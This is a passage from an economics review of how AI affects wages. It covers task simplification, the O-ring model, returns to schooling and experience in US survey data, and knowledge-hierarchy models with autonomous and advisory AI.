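AI can also leave a task with people and make it easier. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and model it alongside automation and augmentation. Suppose employees take calls from customers who threaten to cancel. Augmentation, in their sense, makes every employee faster by the same proportion, whatever their skill. With simplification, the calls take less skill, perhaps because the screen shows the customer's history and a suggested answer, so a new employee does nearly as well as a veteran.

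Several language models rated how AI could affect each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 per cent. The gap between high and low earners narrows, with the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falling by 24 per cent. Automation and augmentation account for most of the rise in average wages, while simplification accounts for most of the narrowing.

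These figures assume that everyone uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt account for less skilled workers' higher cost of adopting it, the ratio still falls by 15 per cent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent. The fall in inequality is therefore the more robust finding, since the average gain depends almost entirely on who adopts AI.

When AI simplifies a task, that is a problem for workers experienced at it. A senior lawyer earns a lot because few people can advise on a settlement. If AI makes such advice easier to give, he keeps the task but loses part of his advantage. In the model, the occupations that gain the most jobs are often those whose relative pay falls the most, because more people can do the work.

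AI can't simplify a task in this way when the veteran's advantage is unrecorded knowledge, like the December rule. Althoff and Reichardt describe workers by five general skills, so a veteran who knows hundreds of such rules looks the same in their model as a newcomer with equal general skills.

Their ranking of skills also differs from Freund and Mann's. Verbal skills lose the most value and mathematical skills keep much of theirs, whereas analytical skills lose value in Freund and Mann's model. The categories don't match exactly, but choosing a degree based on either ranking would be unwise.

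### Nine automated steps and one tacit one

The O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, gives a reason to expect large gains for whoever does the last human step. Its name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product takes several steps, and if one fails, the whole product fails. If the steps succeed or fail independently,

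expected value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where V is the value of the product if everything goes right and each q is the probability that one step succeeds. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes Autor's use of the model to illustrate his point that automating some steps makes the remaining human ones more valuable.

Suppose a contract renewal is worth $100,000 and takes ten steps. Nine of them, such as collecting past orders, calculating prices and drafting terms, use records. The tenth is deciding when to make the offer and to whom, which depends on knowing the customer. If people get each of the nine right 90 per cent of the time, they get all nine right only 39 per cent of the time. If AI gets each right 99 per cent of the time, it gets all nine right 91 per cent of the time.

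A newcomer who doesn't know the customer gets the tenth step right half the time. With AI doing the rest, the renewal's expected value is about $46,000, and even perfect AI could raise it only to $50,000. The account manager gets the tenth step right 90 per cent of the time, which brings the expected value to about $82,000. Her knowledge is worth about $36,500 per renewal. Before AI it was worth about $15,500, because the renewal usually failed for other reasons.

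Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), add that workers can spend the time they save on the steps that remain. Suppose the newcomer uses that time to talk to the customer's staff and now gets the tenth step right 70 per cent of the time. The expected value of his renewals rises to about $64,000. This halves the value of the account manager's advantage, unless she improves too. Workers with tacit knowledge gain the most from extra time only where others can't use that time to catch up.

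Gans and Goldfarb show that partial automation can raise workers' income, and conclude that exposure measures overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. They also find that automation may be profitable only if firms automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve gradually. A worker's income could therefore rise for several years before the firm automates the remaining tasks all at once.

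The formula doesn't fit all work, because a sales plan with one wrong figure is still useful and people can often repair a failed step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps as a chain. A firm may give AI a step that people do better, because accepting a worse result there can be cheaper than breaking the chain to bring in a person. In the paper's data, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. A step that relies on tacit knowledge is therefore safer from automation at the end of the process than in the middle.

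Being essential doesn't guarantee good pay either. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), which models teams whose members may shirk, everyone's wages fall as tasks become more dependent on one another. If pay depends on the project's success and one person's shirking is enough to make it fail, each worker has more to lose by shirking, so the firm can get the same effort for lower wages. Likewise, the account manager's pay could rise by far less than the $36,500 that her knowledge is worth to the firm in the example.

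### Fewer people for the remaining step

An hour of someone's work can become more valuable while the firm needs fewer hours of it. Suppose ten account managers look after 20 customers each and write one plan a year for every customer. A plan used to take ten hours and now takes four. In the same hours, the managers could now write 500 plans a year, but the firm has only 200 customers. Four people could do the planning that used to take ten. If the firm has no other work for the other six, they compete for the remaining jobs, and that competition can hold pay down.

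Autor and Thompson assume in their model that an occupation's share of total output grows when it becomes more productive, so automating the easy tasks doesn't reduce the number of experts, except relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. Yet the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the clerks may have become so productive that they saturated demand for their work. In that case, the 39 per cent rise in pay went to those who kept their jobs, and the figures don't show what happened to the others.

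Some occupations lose nearly all their human work. In the test based on routine tasks, Autor and Thompson found no clear fall in employment among the occupations they expected to become more expert until they excluded four outliers, including telephone operators and lathe operators. Employment in those four had collapsed. The model can't account for such cases because it assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do.

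Tacit business knowledge gives the ten account managers some protection, because they are not interchangeable. A firm that keeps only four loses what the other six know about 120 customers, so it may prefer to keep all ten and find them other work. This protection lasts only as long as customers are hard to hand over. Gans points out that AI can change the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, by reducing the context lost when work passes between people. If AI helped an account manager brief a colleague on a customer in an afternoon, the firm could keep four people for all 200 customers without losing much of what the other six knew.

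## What cheap codified knowledge does to the returns to schooling and experience

Wage surveys record schooling and age, but not what an account manager knows about her customer or which of her tasks AI now does. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) use schooling as a rough measure of codified knowledge, and years since leaving school as a rough measure of what people learn by practice. They expect AI to make codified knowledge plentiful while practical judgement stays scarce. If they are right, pay should come to depend less on schooling and, under some conditions, more on experience.

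### Two kinds of knowledge in one formula

In their model a worker has codified knowledge E, which grows with schooling, and practice-based knowledge T, which grows with experience. AI supplies more codified knowledge, M. Human and machine codified knowledge are perfect substitutes, so they add up:

Z = E + M

For example, a rule of tax law is worth the same to a firm whether the accountant remembers it or the software supplies it. Her sense that a client's figures look wrong belongs in T. Her output is

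Y = Q × [αZ^ρ + (1 − α)T^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and Q covers whatever else affects output in her occupation, such as demand. Economists call this a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity σ measures how easily codified and practice-based knowledge can replace each other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, meaning that they replace each other poorly and more of one raises the other's share of output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. If σ is exactly 1, the shares never change.

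The model assumes that everyone in an occupation earns the same share of their output, whatever their schooling or experience.

### Why the return to schooling falls at any elasticity

If Z rises by 1 per cent, output rises by θ_Z per cent, where

θ_Z = αZ^ρ / [αZ^ρ + (1 − α)T^ρ]

The same figure for practice-based knowledge is θ_T = 1 − θ_Z. Suppose a year of schooling raises E by λ per cent. E is only part of Z, so Z rises by λ × E/Z per cent, and the return to schooling is

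r_S = λ × θ_Z × E/Z

When AI adds to Z, the worker's own part of it, E/Z, gets smaller. What happens to θ_Z depends on σ, and for substitutes it rises. It can never rise enough to make up the difference, which is easier to see after substituting for θ_Z:

r_S = λ × αE / [αZ + (1 − α)T^ρ Z^(1−ρ)]

Since ρ is always below 1, both terms in the denominator grow with Z. The return to schooling therefore falls whatever the elasticity.

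With equal weights (α = ½), an elasticity of one half (so ρ = −1) and E = T = 1, the return to schooling without AI is λ/2, because M is 0, Z is 1 and θ_Z is ½. If M rises to 1, Z doubles, θ_Z falls to ⅓ and the worker supplies half of Z, so the return falls by two thirds to λ/6. If λ is 15 per cent, a year of schooling raises pay by 7.5 per cent without AI and by 2.5 per cent with it.

In this example, the educated worker's output rises by a third. A colleague with the same experience and half her codified knowledge increases his output by 80 per cent, from 0.67 to 1.2. If pay follows output, both earn more, but her lead over him shrinks from 50 per cent to 11 per cent.

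### Experience, and routines that go out of date

The return to experience is θ_T × g, where g is the percentage that another year of practice adds to T. People learn fastest at the beginning, so g is larger for beginners than for veterans. In the example, θ_T rises from ½ to ⅔, which raises the return to experience by a third. A third year of work that adds 6 per cent to a worker's practical knowledge used to raise her pay by 3 per cent and now raises it by 4 per cent.

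This result, unlike the one for schooling, depends on the elasticity. The same doubling of Z gives:

| Elasticity σ | Change in return to schooling | Change in return to experience |
|---|---|---|
| ½ (complements) | −67% | +33% |
| 1 | −50% | none |
| 2 (substitutes) | −41% | −17% |

Experienced workers could still gain if the return to experience fell, because the return is a percentage of pay and pay itself may be rising. The dollar value of T rises in all three rows, because people get more out of good judgement when they have more codified knowledge to apply it to.

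Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that σ is below 1. The exposure data don't establish this, and some economists build models on the opposite premise, that AI supplies the tacit or context-specific knowledge.

They then allow for experience that goes out of date. An account manager may have spent years mastering a quoting spreadsheet that nobody will open again. If AI wipes out a fraction Ω of the value of such routines, and q is the stock of them that a worker has built up, the return to another year of experience changes by

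(change in θ_T) × g − (change in Ω) × (routines added that year)

Suppose the first term adds 0.5 per cent to a worker's pay in her third year and 0.1 per cent in her twenty-fifth, while outdated routines reduce her pay by 0.2 per cent in both years. The return then rises by 0.3 percentage points in the third year and falls by 0.1 percentage points in the twenty-fifth.

With this extra term, the model can fit a return to experience that rises throughout a career, falls throughout, or rises early and falls late, so a late-career fall is weak evidence for the model. The model does predict a fall in the return to schooling, but it predicts this at any elasticity, so only the early-career rise can help show whether practical knowledge is a complement.

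### US pay before and after ChatGPT

To test the model, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey, from January 2018 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by an AI exposure index that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. They then compared the top quarter, which includes software developers, accountants, secretaries and financial managers, with the bottom quarter, which includes truck drivers, janitors and waiters. The main estimates use 315,930 observations in 253 occupations.

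The test here is whether the returns to schooling changed more in exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, whereas studies of such shocks usually compare changes in pay. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay among people in the same exposed occupation (a log point is about 1 per cent for small changes). Afterwards the figure was 6.9, while in the least exposed occupations it stayed at 1.7. The return in exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed, so an exposed worker with 16 years of schooling lost about 2.2 log points of her pay lead over a colleague with 12.

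The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years out of school, did not clearly change at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 log points at twenty-five. On the fitted curve, the effect is zero at 18.1 years.

That last figure is the point at which another year of experience stops adding to the gain over entrants, not the point at which experienced workers start to lose. The yearly effects add up to a peak gain of about 2.8 log points at 18.1 years, and the gain is still 2.4 log points at 25 years.

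| Years since school | Change in return to another year | Gain relative to entrants | Change in pay, 16 years of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31 | 0 | −5.9 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.9 | −5.0 |
| 15 | +0.05 | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| 18.1 | 0 | +2.8 | −3.1 |
| 25 | −0.12 | +2.4 | −3.5 |
| 35 | −0.29 | +0.4 | −5.5 |

All figures are in log points. The last column is the most relevant to the hypothesis that experienced workers gain. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a graduate with fifteen years of experience in an exposed occupation earned 3.2 log points less than she would have if her pay had followed the comparison group's. The other entries in that column are calculated from the fitted curve, and all are negative. On these numbers, experience protected graduates from part of a loss, but no group of graduates gained.

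The level of pay is also the least reliable part of the analysis. The model makes no prediction about it, and the comparison is with truck drivers and waiters, whose pay may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

### How well the estimates hold up

The table gives some of the checks, again in log points. "Unclear" marks an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Version | Schooling | Experience, year 3 | Experience, year 25 |
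|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 | +0.26 | −0.12 |
| Pretend release in January 2020 | −0.02 (unclear) | −0.06 (unclear) | +0.06 (unclear) |
| Own earlier returns for each occupation | −0.58 | +0.26 | −0.11 |
| Without computing and mathematical jobs | −0.49 | +0.28 | −0.11 |
| Task-based exposure index | −0.42 | +0.06 (unclear) | −0.09 |
| Exposure to language modelling only | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.33 | −0.10 |
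| Second-lowest quarter against lowest | −0.49 | +0.03 (unclear) | −0.01 (unclear) |

Neither the pandemic nor the layoffs at technology firms that began around the time of ChatGPT's release produced the pattern. The early rows show a steady gap in the return to schooling between exposed and comparison occupations before the release.

The bottom row casts doubt on the schooling result. It compares two groups that have little to do with AI, yet the return to schooling fell by almost as much as in the main estimate. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reply that this gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, while the gap in the main comparison was not. That is a fair answer, but it implies that something other than AI can produce a fall of this size. Schooling also barely overlaps between their main groups. Workers average 10 to 14 years of it in the least exposed occupations and 13 to 19 in the most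 exposed, so a general fall in the value of advanced degrees could look like an effect of AI.

The timing is also odd, because AI improved steadily but the return to schooling did not fall steadily. It fell by 0.91 log points in the first year after the release. In the next two years it was 0.35 and 0.12 below its starting point, neither clearly different from zero, and in the year that began in November 2025 it was 1.01 below. If AI lowers the return to schooling by supplying codified knowledge, the fall should be largest for exposure to language models, but it is the smallest among the real comparisons. Exposure to image generation gave a fall of 0.70. Levy Yeyati and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory because the components of the index are closely correlated.

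The early rise in the returns to experience depends on the choice of exposure index. It nearly vanishes with the task-based index, which measures whether a language model could save people time on each task. More flexible curves have the same general shape, but none of their early estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the crossing point moves between about 13 and 19 years. A formal sensitivity test measures how far the trends could have diverged after ChatGPT's release before the first-year result disappears. At 95 per cent confidence, the schooling result holds for a divergence up to 0.7 times as large as the biggest one seen before the release, but the early experience result holds only up to 0.1 times. Late in the career, the returns may already have been diverging before the release.

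The early rise in the return to experience is also larger than the model predicts with the numbers from the worked example. With those numbers, the return to schooling falls by the observed 7 per cent if AI supplies only about 5 per cent as much codified knowledge as the worker has. The return to experience then rises by about 2.5 per cent. For that to equal the observed rise of 0.26 log points, another year of experience would already have to be worth about 10 log points. In exposed occupations before ChatGPT, it was worth an average of 1.3 log points between five and twenty-five years out of school. The return is higher early on, but surely not that high. Stronger complementarity, a heavier weight on codified knowledge, or a change in who works in these occupations would bring the model closer to the data.

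### Which young workers are left

Levy Yeyati and colleagues name this selection as a main limitation, because employment of young people has fallen in the most exposed occupations. Selection could narrow or widen the measured pay gap between beginners and experienced workers, even if nobody's pay changes. Suppose the less able half of a firm's graduates start at $20 an hour, the more able half start at $30, and everyone earns $5 more by the third year. Average pay is then $25 for beginners and $30 for third-years. If the firm stops hiring the less able half, new beginners average $30 and the gap disappears. If it keeps hiring everyone but lets the less able half go before their third year, third-years average $35 and the gap doubles.

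Selection could therefore have hidden part of a real rise in the return to experience, or created the appearance of a rise when there was none. Workers' average schooling and experience changed no more in highly exposed occupations than in others. The share of workers under thirty fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, but that decline began before ChatGPT. The survey doesn't measure ability, and the obvious remedy would be to follow the same people over time.

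Years since school are a poor guide to a person's position in a firm. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, separate age from seniority, using data on new positions in knowledge-intensive US industries. By 2026, starting pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure had fallen relative to those at the 10th by about 7.5 per cent in junior positions and 3.2 per cent in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior positions. Pay in junior positions fell for workers of every age, including those over 40.

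This supports the idea that people in senior posts are better protected, but 45-year-olds in junior posts got no such protection from their years of work. Their experience may be in a different kind of work, like that of the warehouse worker who has just moved into sales. Or AI may do much of a junior job regardless of who holds it, as the rule about expert tasks would predict.

Azar and colleagues also find that the annual rate at which workers in exposed occupations moved directly to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Their decisions to leave also depended less on pay, which gives employers more power to set wages. This hurts workers who rely on rival offers to get paid for what they know. It also casts doubt on the CES model's assumption that everyone in an occupation receives the same proportion of what they produce. If employers gained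 more power over beginners than over veterans, the return to experience would rise without any change in the value of experience.

### The Dallas Fed's 205 occupations

An earlier and simpler study, Davis's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026), sorts 205 occupations by their experience premium, calculated from official estimates of entry-level and experienced pay. The median premium was 40 per cent. It was below 10 per cent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents, and above 100 per cent for lawyers, credit analysts and marketing specialists.

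Across all 205, there was no relationship between AI exposure and the growth of pay after 2022. Davis then let the effect of exposure depend on the experience premium:

effect of exposure on wage growth = b + d × experience premium

In occupations with no experience premium, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with annual wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. The difference was −0.05 points at the median premium, too small to distinguish from zero, and +0.2 points at the 90th percentile. It becomes positive at a premium of about 50 per cent, so exposure was associated with faster wage growth only in occupations where experience raises pay more than usual.

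Davis takes a high experience premium as a sign of tacit knowledge. He reasons that in such an occupation AI replaces beginners who have only book learning and complements workers who also have tacit knowledge. The explanation fits, but the premium is a loose measure of tacit knowledge. Lawyers' pay, for example, may rise steeply with experience because the less successful ones leave, or because trainees accept low pay at first, as in Becker's theory.

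A change in the mix of workers could also produce the result by itself. Suppose beginners fall from 20 to 15 per cent of the staff. If beginners earn $30 an hour and experienced people earn $60, average pay rises from $54 to $55.50, or by 2.8 per cent. If experienced people earn $33 instead, the average rises by 0.5 per cent. The difference in Davis's estimates between a zero premium and a very high one is about half a percentage point a year, or 1.4 per cent over three years. A modest drop in junior hiring could account for all of it, and Davis himself points out that employment of young workers fell in exposed fields.

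### How far the two wage studies agree

Both studies distinguish codified from tacit knowledge, and both find a pattern that this distinction could explain, but they measure different things. Davis writes that returns to experience are increasing in exposed occupations, but he measured how average pay grew in occupations where experience already paid well, not whether the pay gap between beginners and veterans widened. Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured that gap and found that it had widened for most of the career.

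In both studies, experienced workers had better results than inexperienced ones. The studies differ on whether experienced workers are better off than they would have been without AI. Davis is hopeful about those in high-premium occupations, whereas in the other study even the best-protected graduates lose about 3 per cent. Davis also puts all experienced workers in a single category, so he could not have seen that their advantage shrinks late in the career and is almost gone at thirty-five years.

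The studies also disagree about average pay. Davis's flat line is hard to reconcile with the losses that Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate for graduates, or with the 4.9 per cent fall in median hourly pay by 2025 that Azar and colleagues report for highly exposed occupations in the group of industries they study. One likely reason is that both of the later studies do more to compare like with like. Levy Yeyati and colleagues adjust for workers' characteristics, while Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same industry and year and adjust for how easily the job can be done from home. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, fall somewhere between, finding a positive effect of AI on wage growth that weakened markedly once language models arrived.

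Since all these studies cover the United States over much the same years, their agreement on the relative position of experienced workers is weaker evidence than agreement across separate countries or periods would be. Neither Davis nor Levy Yeyati and colleagues measure how long people have been with their present employer, so their estimates could miss a rise or fall in the value of knowledge specific to one employer, such as the account manager's knowledge of her own finance department. The T in the model doesn't include this kind of knowledge, because a worker keeps her T when she changes employers.

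### Absawy's rising education premium

In the working paper *The effect of artificial intelligence technology on the returns to human capital*, Absawy (2026) also combines the Current Population Survey with occupational AI exposure but reaches the opposite conclusion about schooling, finding a rising education premium. Levy Yeyati and colleagues think the treatment of high earners may explain the difference.

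To protect people's privacy, the Census Bureau does not publish the exact pay of the highest earners. Until March 2023, it recorded anyone above $2,884.61 a week, about $150,000 a year, as earning exactly that amount. In April it began replacing this cap with the average pay of the top 3 per cent, recalculated every month. A lawyer on $4,000 a week appeared to earn $2,885 before the change and might appear to earn $5,000 after it, with no change in her actual pay. The cap affects 11.5 per cent of observations in the most exposed occupations and only 0.7 per cent in the least exposed. Within the exposed group, it affects 19 per cent of people with postgraduate education but under 3 per cent of those who stopped at high school. The change therefore makes the education premium in exposed occupations appear to jump in the published figures a few months after ChatGPT came out.

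Levy Yeyati and colleagues avoid this by recording only that such a person earns more than some threshold and estimating how much more with a statistical model. When they instead applied the old cap to every month of the data, the return to schooling still fell, by 0.53 log points. When they used the new Census figures as reported, it fell by only 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The results for experience held in both cases.

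So the schooling result depends heavily on what one assumes about people earning over $150,000. Their assumption seems better, because the face-value method gives every top earner in a month the same pay, which removes any pay difference that schooling makes among them. But even the face-value method only erased the fall in their data and did not turn it into a rise, so something else must account for the rest of the disagreement, perhaps how Absawy groups occupations or measures education. Rerunning Absawy's analysis with the old cap in every month would show how much of the rise is real.

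Other evidence points to a fall in the return to schooling, though not necessarily one caused by AI. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín put the US college premium at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026. If those figures are in logs, as is usual, graduates earned 87 per cent more than non-graduates in 2022 and 78 per cent more in 2026. They link about 28 per cent of the fall to AI exposure but call the link noncausal, and the blog's own comment is that AI is not driving the change. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied job postings by neighbourhood up to 2024 and found that the pay gain associated with AI exposure was smaller where education was higher.

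Rapid growth in the US premium had already ended by the early 2000s, according to *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025). Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) explain this without AI in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. New technologies require skilled people at first, but fewer of them as the technologies age. Inventors produced new technologies faster from the 1970s and slowed down in the 2000s, so in their model the premium rises by 32 per cent and then starts to fall in the 2010s. By the same logic, AI could raise demand for graduates while it is new, which would make a rising premium like Absawy's less surprising.

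## How firms divide work between AI, junior staff and experts

The CES model treats each worker as if she produced alone. In most firms, though, an employee who gets stuck asks a colleague who knows more. Her output then depends on who answers, and that colleague's pay depends on how many people he can help. AI could replace either of them. The economist Luis Garicano published a model of this arrangement in 2000, and other economists have since added AI to it.

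### Garicano's knowledge hierarchy

In the version of the model now in use, each person has knowledge z between 0 and 1, the share of problems she can solve without help. Each worker attempts one problem at a time. A solved problem is worth 1 to the firm and an unsolved one nothing. A worker who fails can take the problem to an expert. Each request takes a fraction h of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer.

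A worker fails with probability 1 − z, so she takes up h(1 − z) of the expert's time on average. One expert can therefore help

n(z) = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. If h is 0.1, an expert can help 12.5 novices who solve 20 per cent of problems alone, or 20 workers who solve half.

Knowledge is tacit here in that nobody can tell who is able to solve a problem until someone tries it, and experts can't write out a plan in advance. Otherwise the firm would send each problem straight to the right person. Letting less knowledgeable people try first keeps routine work away from the expert. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions.

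As a baseline for measuring AI's effect on pay, consider the model without AI, with knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1 and h equal to 0.1. The top 5 per cent are then experts and everyone else is a worker. A novice with knowledge 0.2 gets help from an expert with knowledge 0.97, and together they solve 97 per cent of the novice's problems. Of that 0.97, about 0.10 goes to the expert and the novice keeps 0.87. Someone with knowledge 0.9 is still a worker in this model and earns 0.98, though most offices would consider her an expert.

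### Autonomous AI with a worker's knowledge

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) add AI to this hierarchy. Unlike Levy Yeyati and colleagues, they assume that AI learns tacit knowledge from examples, as people do, and that firms can then use that knowledge on any computer. In their model, tacit knowledge therefore doesn't protect a person unless they know more than the AI.

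Suppose the AI has knowledge 0.5 and is autonomous, meaning it can take on problems itself as well as answer questions. Computing power is so plentiful that some AI agents have no person to work with. These agents work alone and solve half their problems, so competition sets the rent of any agent at 0.5.

The person with knowledge 0.9 can now direct n(0.5) = 20 agents. With her help they solve 90 per cent of their problems, and after paying their rent she earns

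20 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 8

She has changed from a worker into an expert, and her pay has risen from 0.98 to 8.

AI can also answer the novice's questions. One agent can help 12.5 novices like her, so each pays 0.5/12.5 = 0.04 towards its rent. With the AI's help she solves half her problems and earns

0.5 × (1 − 1/12.5) = 0.46

That is more than the 0.2 she would produce alone, but less than the 0.87 she earned before AI arrived, when an expert who could solve almost anything answered her questions. That expert now earns far more by directing AI agents instead. If knowledge is evenly spread, the novice can earn slightly more, 0.47, by asking a person with knowledge 0.53, but her pay has still fallen by nearly half since AI arrived.

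In this example, everyone with knowledge above about 0.55 gains and everyone below it loses. Average pay almost triples, even though 55 per cent of people are worse off. Ide and Talamàs show more generally that AI with a worker's level of knowledge moves people from routine work into problem-solving, and that those who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before. A person whose knowledge equals the AI's always loses, because the firm can rent an agent to do exactly what she does.

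Ide and Talamàs mention two anecdotal signs of such changes. In a study of investment banks, junior analysts were losing contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved the analysts. In a 2022 survey of merger lawyers, AI had freed junior lawyers for more complex work. Both fit the model's prediction that some junior people move up and the rest lose their best helpers.

The expert's pay of 8 depends on the assumption that each agent detects its own failures and refers them to her. If she also had to spend 3 per cent of her time checking each agent's work, she could direct only 12.5 agents and would earn 5. An AI system that is often wrong without detecting it is therefore worth much less to her than one that fails just as often but flags its failures.

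### Autonomous AI with an expert's knowledge

If the AI's knowledge rises to 0.97, it exceeds that of many people who were experts before. People now move in the opposite direction, from problem-solving into routine work. Someone with knowledge 0.96 who used to earn 1.09 as an expert becomes a worker, and her pay falls to 0.97.

The novice gains slightly. An AI agent helps her about as well as her old expert did, and she now earns 0.97 × (1 − 1/12.5) = 0.89. The most knowledgeable people also gain, because they can direct AI agents and rarely have to step in. A person who can solve every problem earned 1.94 before AI and now earns 10. People in between, with knowledge from roughly 0.64 to 0.97, lose.

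They include the person with knowledge 0.9. She earned 8 when the AI had knowledge 0.5. With the better AI, she no longer knows more than the AI does, so she is a worker again and earns 0.96, slightly less than before there was any AI.

Ide and Talamàs find that the most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI whenever getting help takes little enough time and the AI can't solve everything. If it can, they lose. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough.

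### AI that only advises

Many AI systems can answer questions but can't do a job by themselves, or aren't legally allowed to. Ide and Talamàs call such AI non-autonomous. Because it can't produce anything alone, spare computing power has no other use and its rent falls to zero. If the novice took her questions to non-autonomous AI with knowledge 0.5, she would pay nothing for the help and earn 0.50 instead of 0.46.

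She would refuse, however, because experts have no AI agents to direct and can still help her earn 0.87. In the model, people use advisory AI only if its knowledge exceeds what the least knowledgeable person earned before AI, which is 0.85 in this example. So advisory AI with knowledge of 0.5 goes unused, and nobody's pay changes.

At 0.97, it matters a great deal. The novice earns 0.97, more than under any alternative. Pay for the person who can solve everything falls from 1.94 to 1.26, because workers can get nearly as good an answer for free. The table gives pay in each case, with knowledge evenly spread and h at 0.1.

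| Person's knowledge | Before AI | Autonomous AI, 0.5 | Advisory AI, 0.5 | Autonomous AI, 0.97 | Advisory AI, 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 8.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 1.94 | 10.00 | 1.94 | 10.00 | 1.26 |

The exact figures assume that knowledge is spread evenly, but Ide and Talamàs prove the general pattern for any spread. The least knowledgeable workers do best with good advisory AI, and the most knowledgeable do best with autonomous AI. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because all the computing power is used. A rule that kept a person in charge of every task would therefore make pay more equal but reduce output.

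Whether AI is autonomous depends on more than its ability. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, gives the example of radiology. Demand for radiologists and their pay have reached record highs, even though the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them, and AI models were beating them on some benchmarks by 2017. Garicano attributes this to legal liability and the variety of real cases, which still keep a person in charge of each one.

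### Do novices or experts gain more in experiments?

In most early experiments with language models, the weakest performers gained most. In 2023 Noy and Zhang studied 444 college-educated professionals, some of whom could use ChatGPT. Those with access worked faster and produced better work, and people who had done worse without AI improved more. In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, the lower-performing half improved by about 43 per cent and the upper half by 17 per cent. Novices also gained most at a customer-support firm.

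These studies compared people within one occupation or firm, where employers have already selected staff with similar schooling. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compared people with very different amounts of schooling. The researchers recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, some of whom had completed more than half of a degree or other postsecondary course, while the rest had less education. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a report and write a reply proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model.

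Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, its lead was 0.139, so AI closed about three quarters of the gap. Both groups improved with AI, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834. Participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Among those who had used AI, the less educated scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than the more educated.

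The task required no knowledge of a particular firm, and Cruces and colleagues had loaded the report into the assistant beforehand, so the AI had all the context it needed. This is the right design for measuring the value of education, but it leaves out the advantage an account manager has over a newcomer.

Other studies found larger gains for skilled people. Cruces and colleagues cite data on more than 160,000 software developers, which showed gains for experienced developers but little sign of any for beginners. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice helped the stronger performers and hurt the weaker ones. In a university debating competition, the more able debaters benefited more.

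Ide and Talamàs think that AI's autonomy can explain why some studies find that it favours novices and others don't. In the experiments that favoured novices, AI advised people who still did the work. For the opposite result, they cite a study of job postings, which found that after ChatGPT came out, firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones. They read this as a sign that firms saw AI as a basic worker and no longer wanted to hire people for the same tasks.

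This probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received advice, and the weaker ones still did worse. In slides from November 2025, Ide and Talamàs group the debating study with studies in which AI arguably helps with routine work, but an AI that helps someone prepare for a debate looks more like an adviser. Another explanation is that people need some knowledge to tell good advice from bad. General advice about pricing may work very well for one Kenyan shop and ruin another, so the owner has to judge whether it suits hers. In the Argentine experiment, by contrast, the report contained almost everything needed to judge the AI's answer.

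The choice of baseline also matters. The experiments by Noy and Zhang and by Cruces and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had neither AI nor a colleague's help. In the hierarchy, this is like comparing the novice's 0.46 with the 0.2 she would produce alone. A novice can do much better in such an experiment and still lose pay when her firm adopts AI, if its experts stop answering her questions. The customer-support study found gains inside a working firm, but higher output there doesn't show how pay would change once other firms also adopted AI and reorganised.

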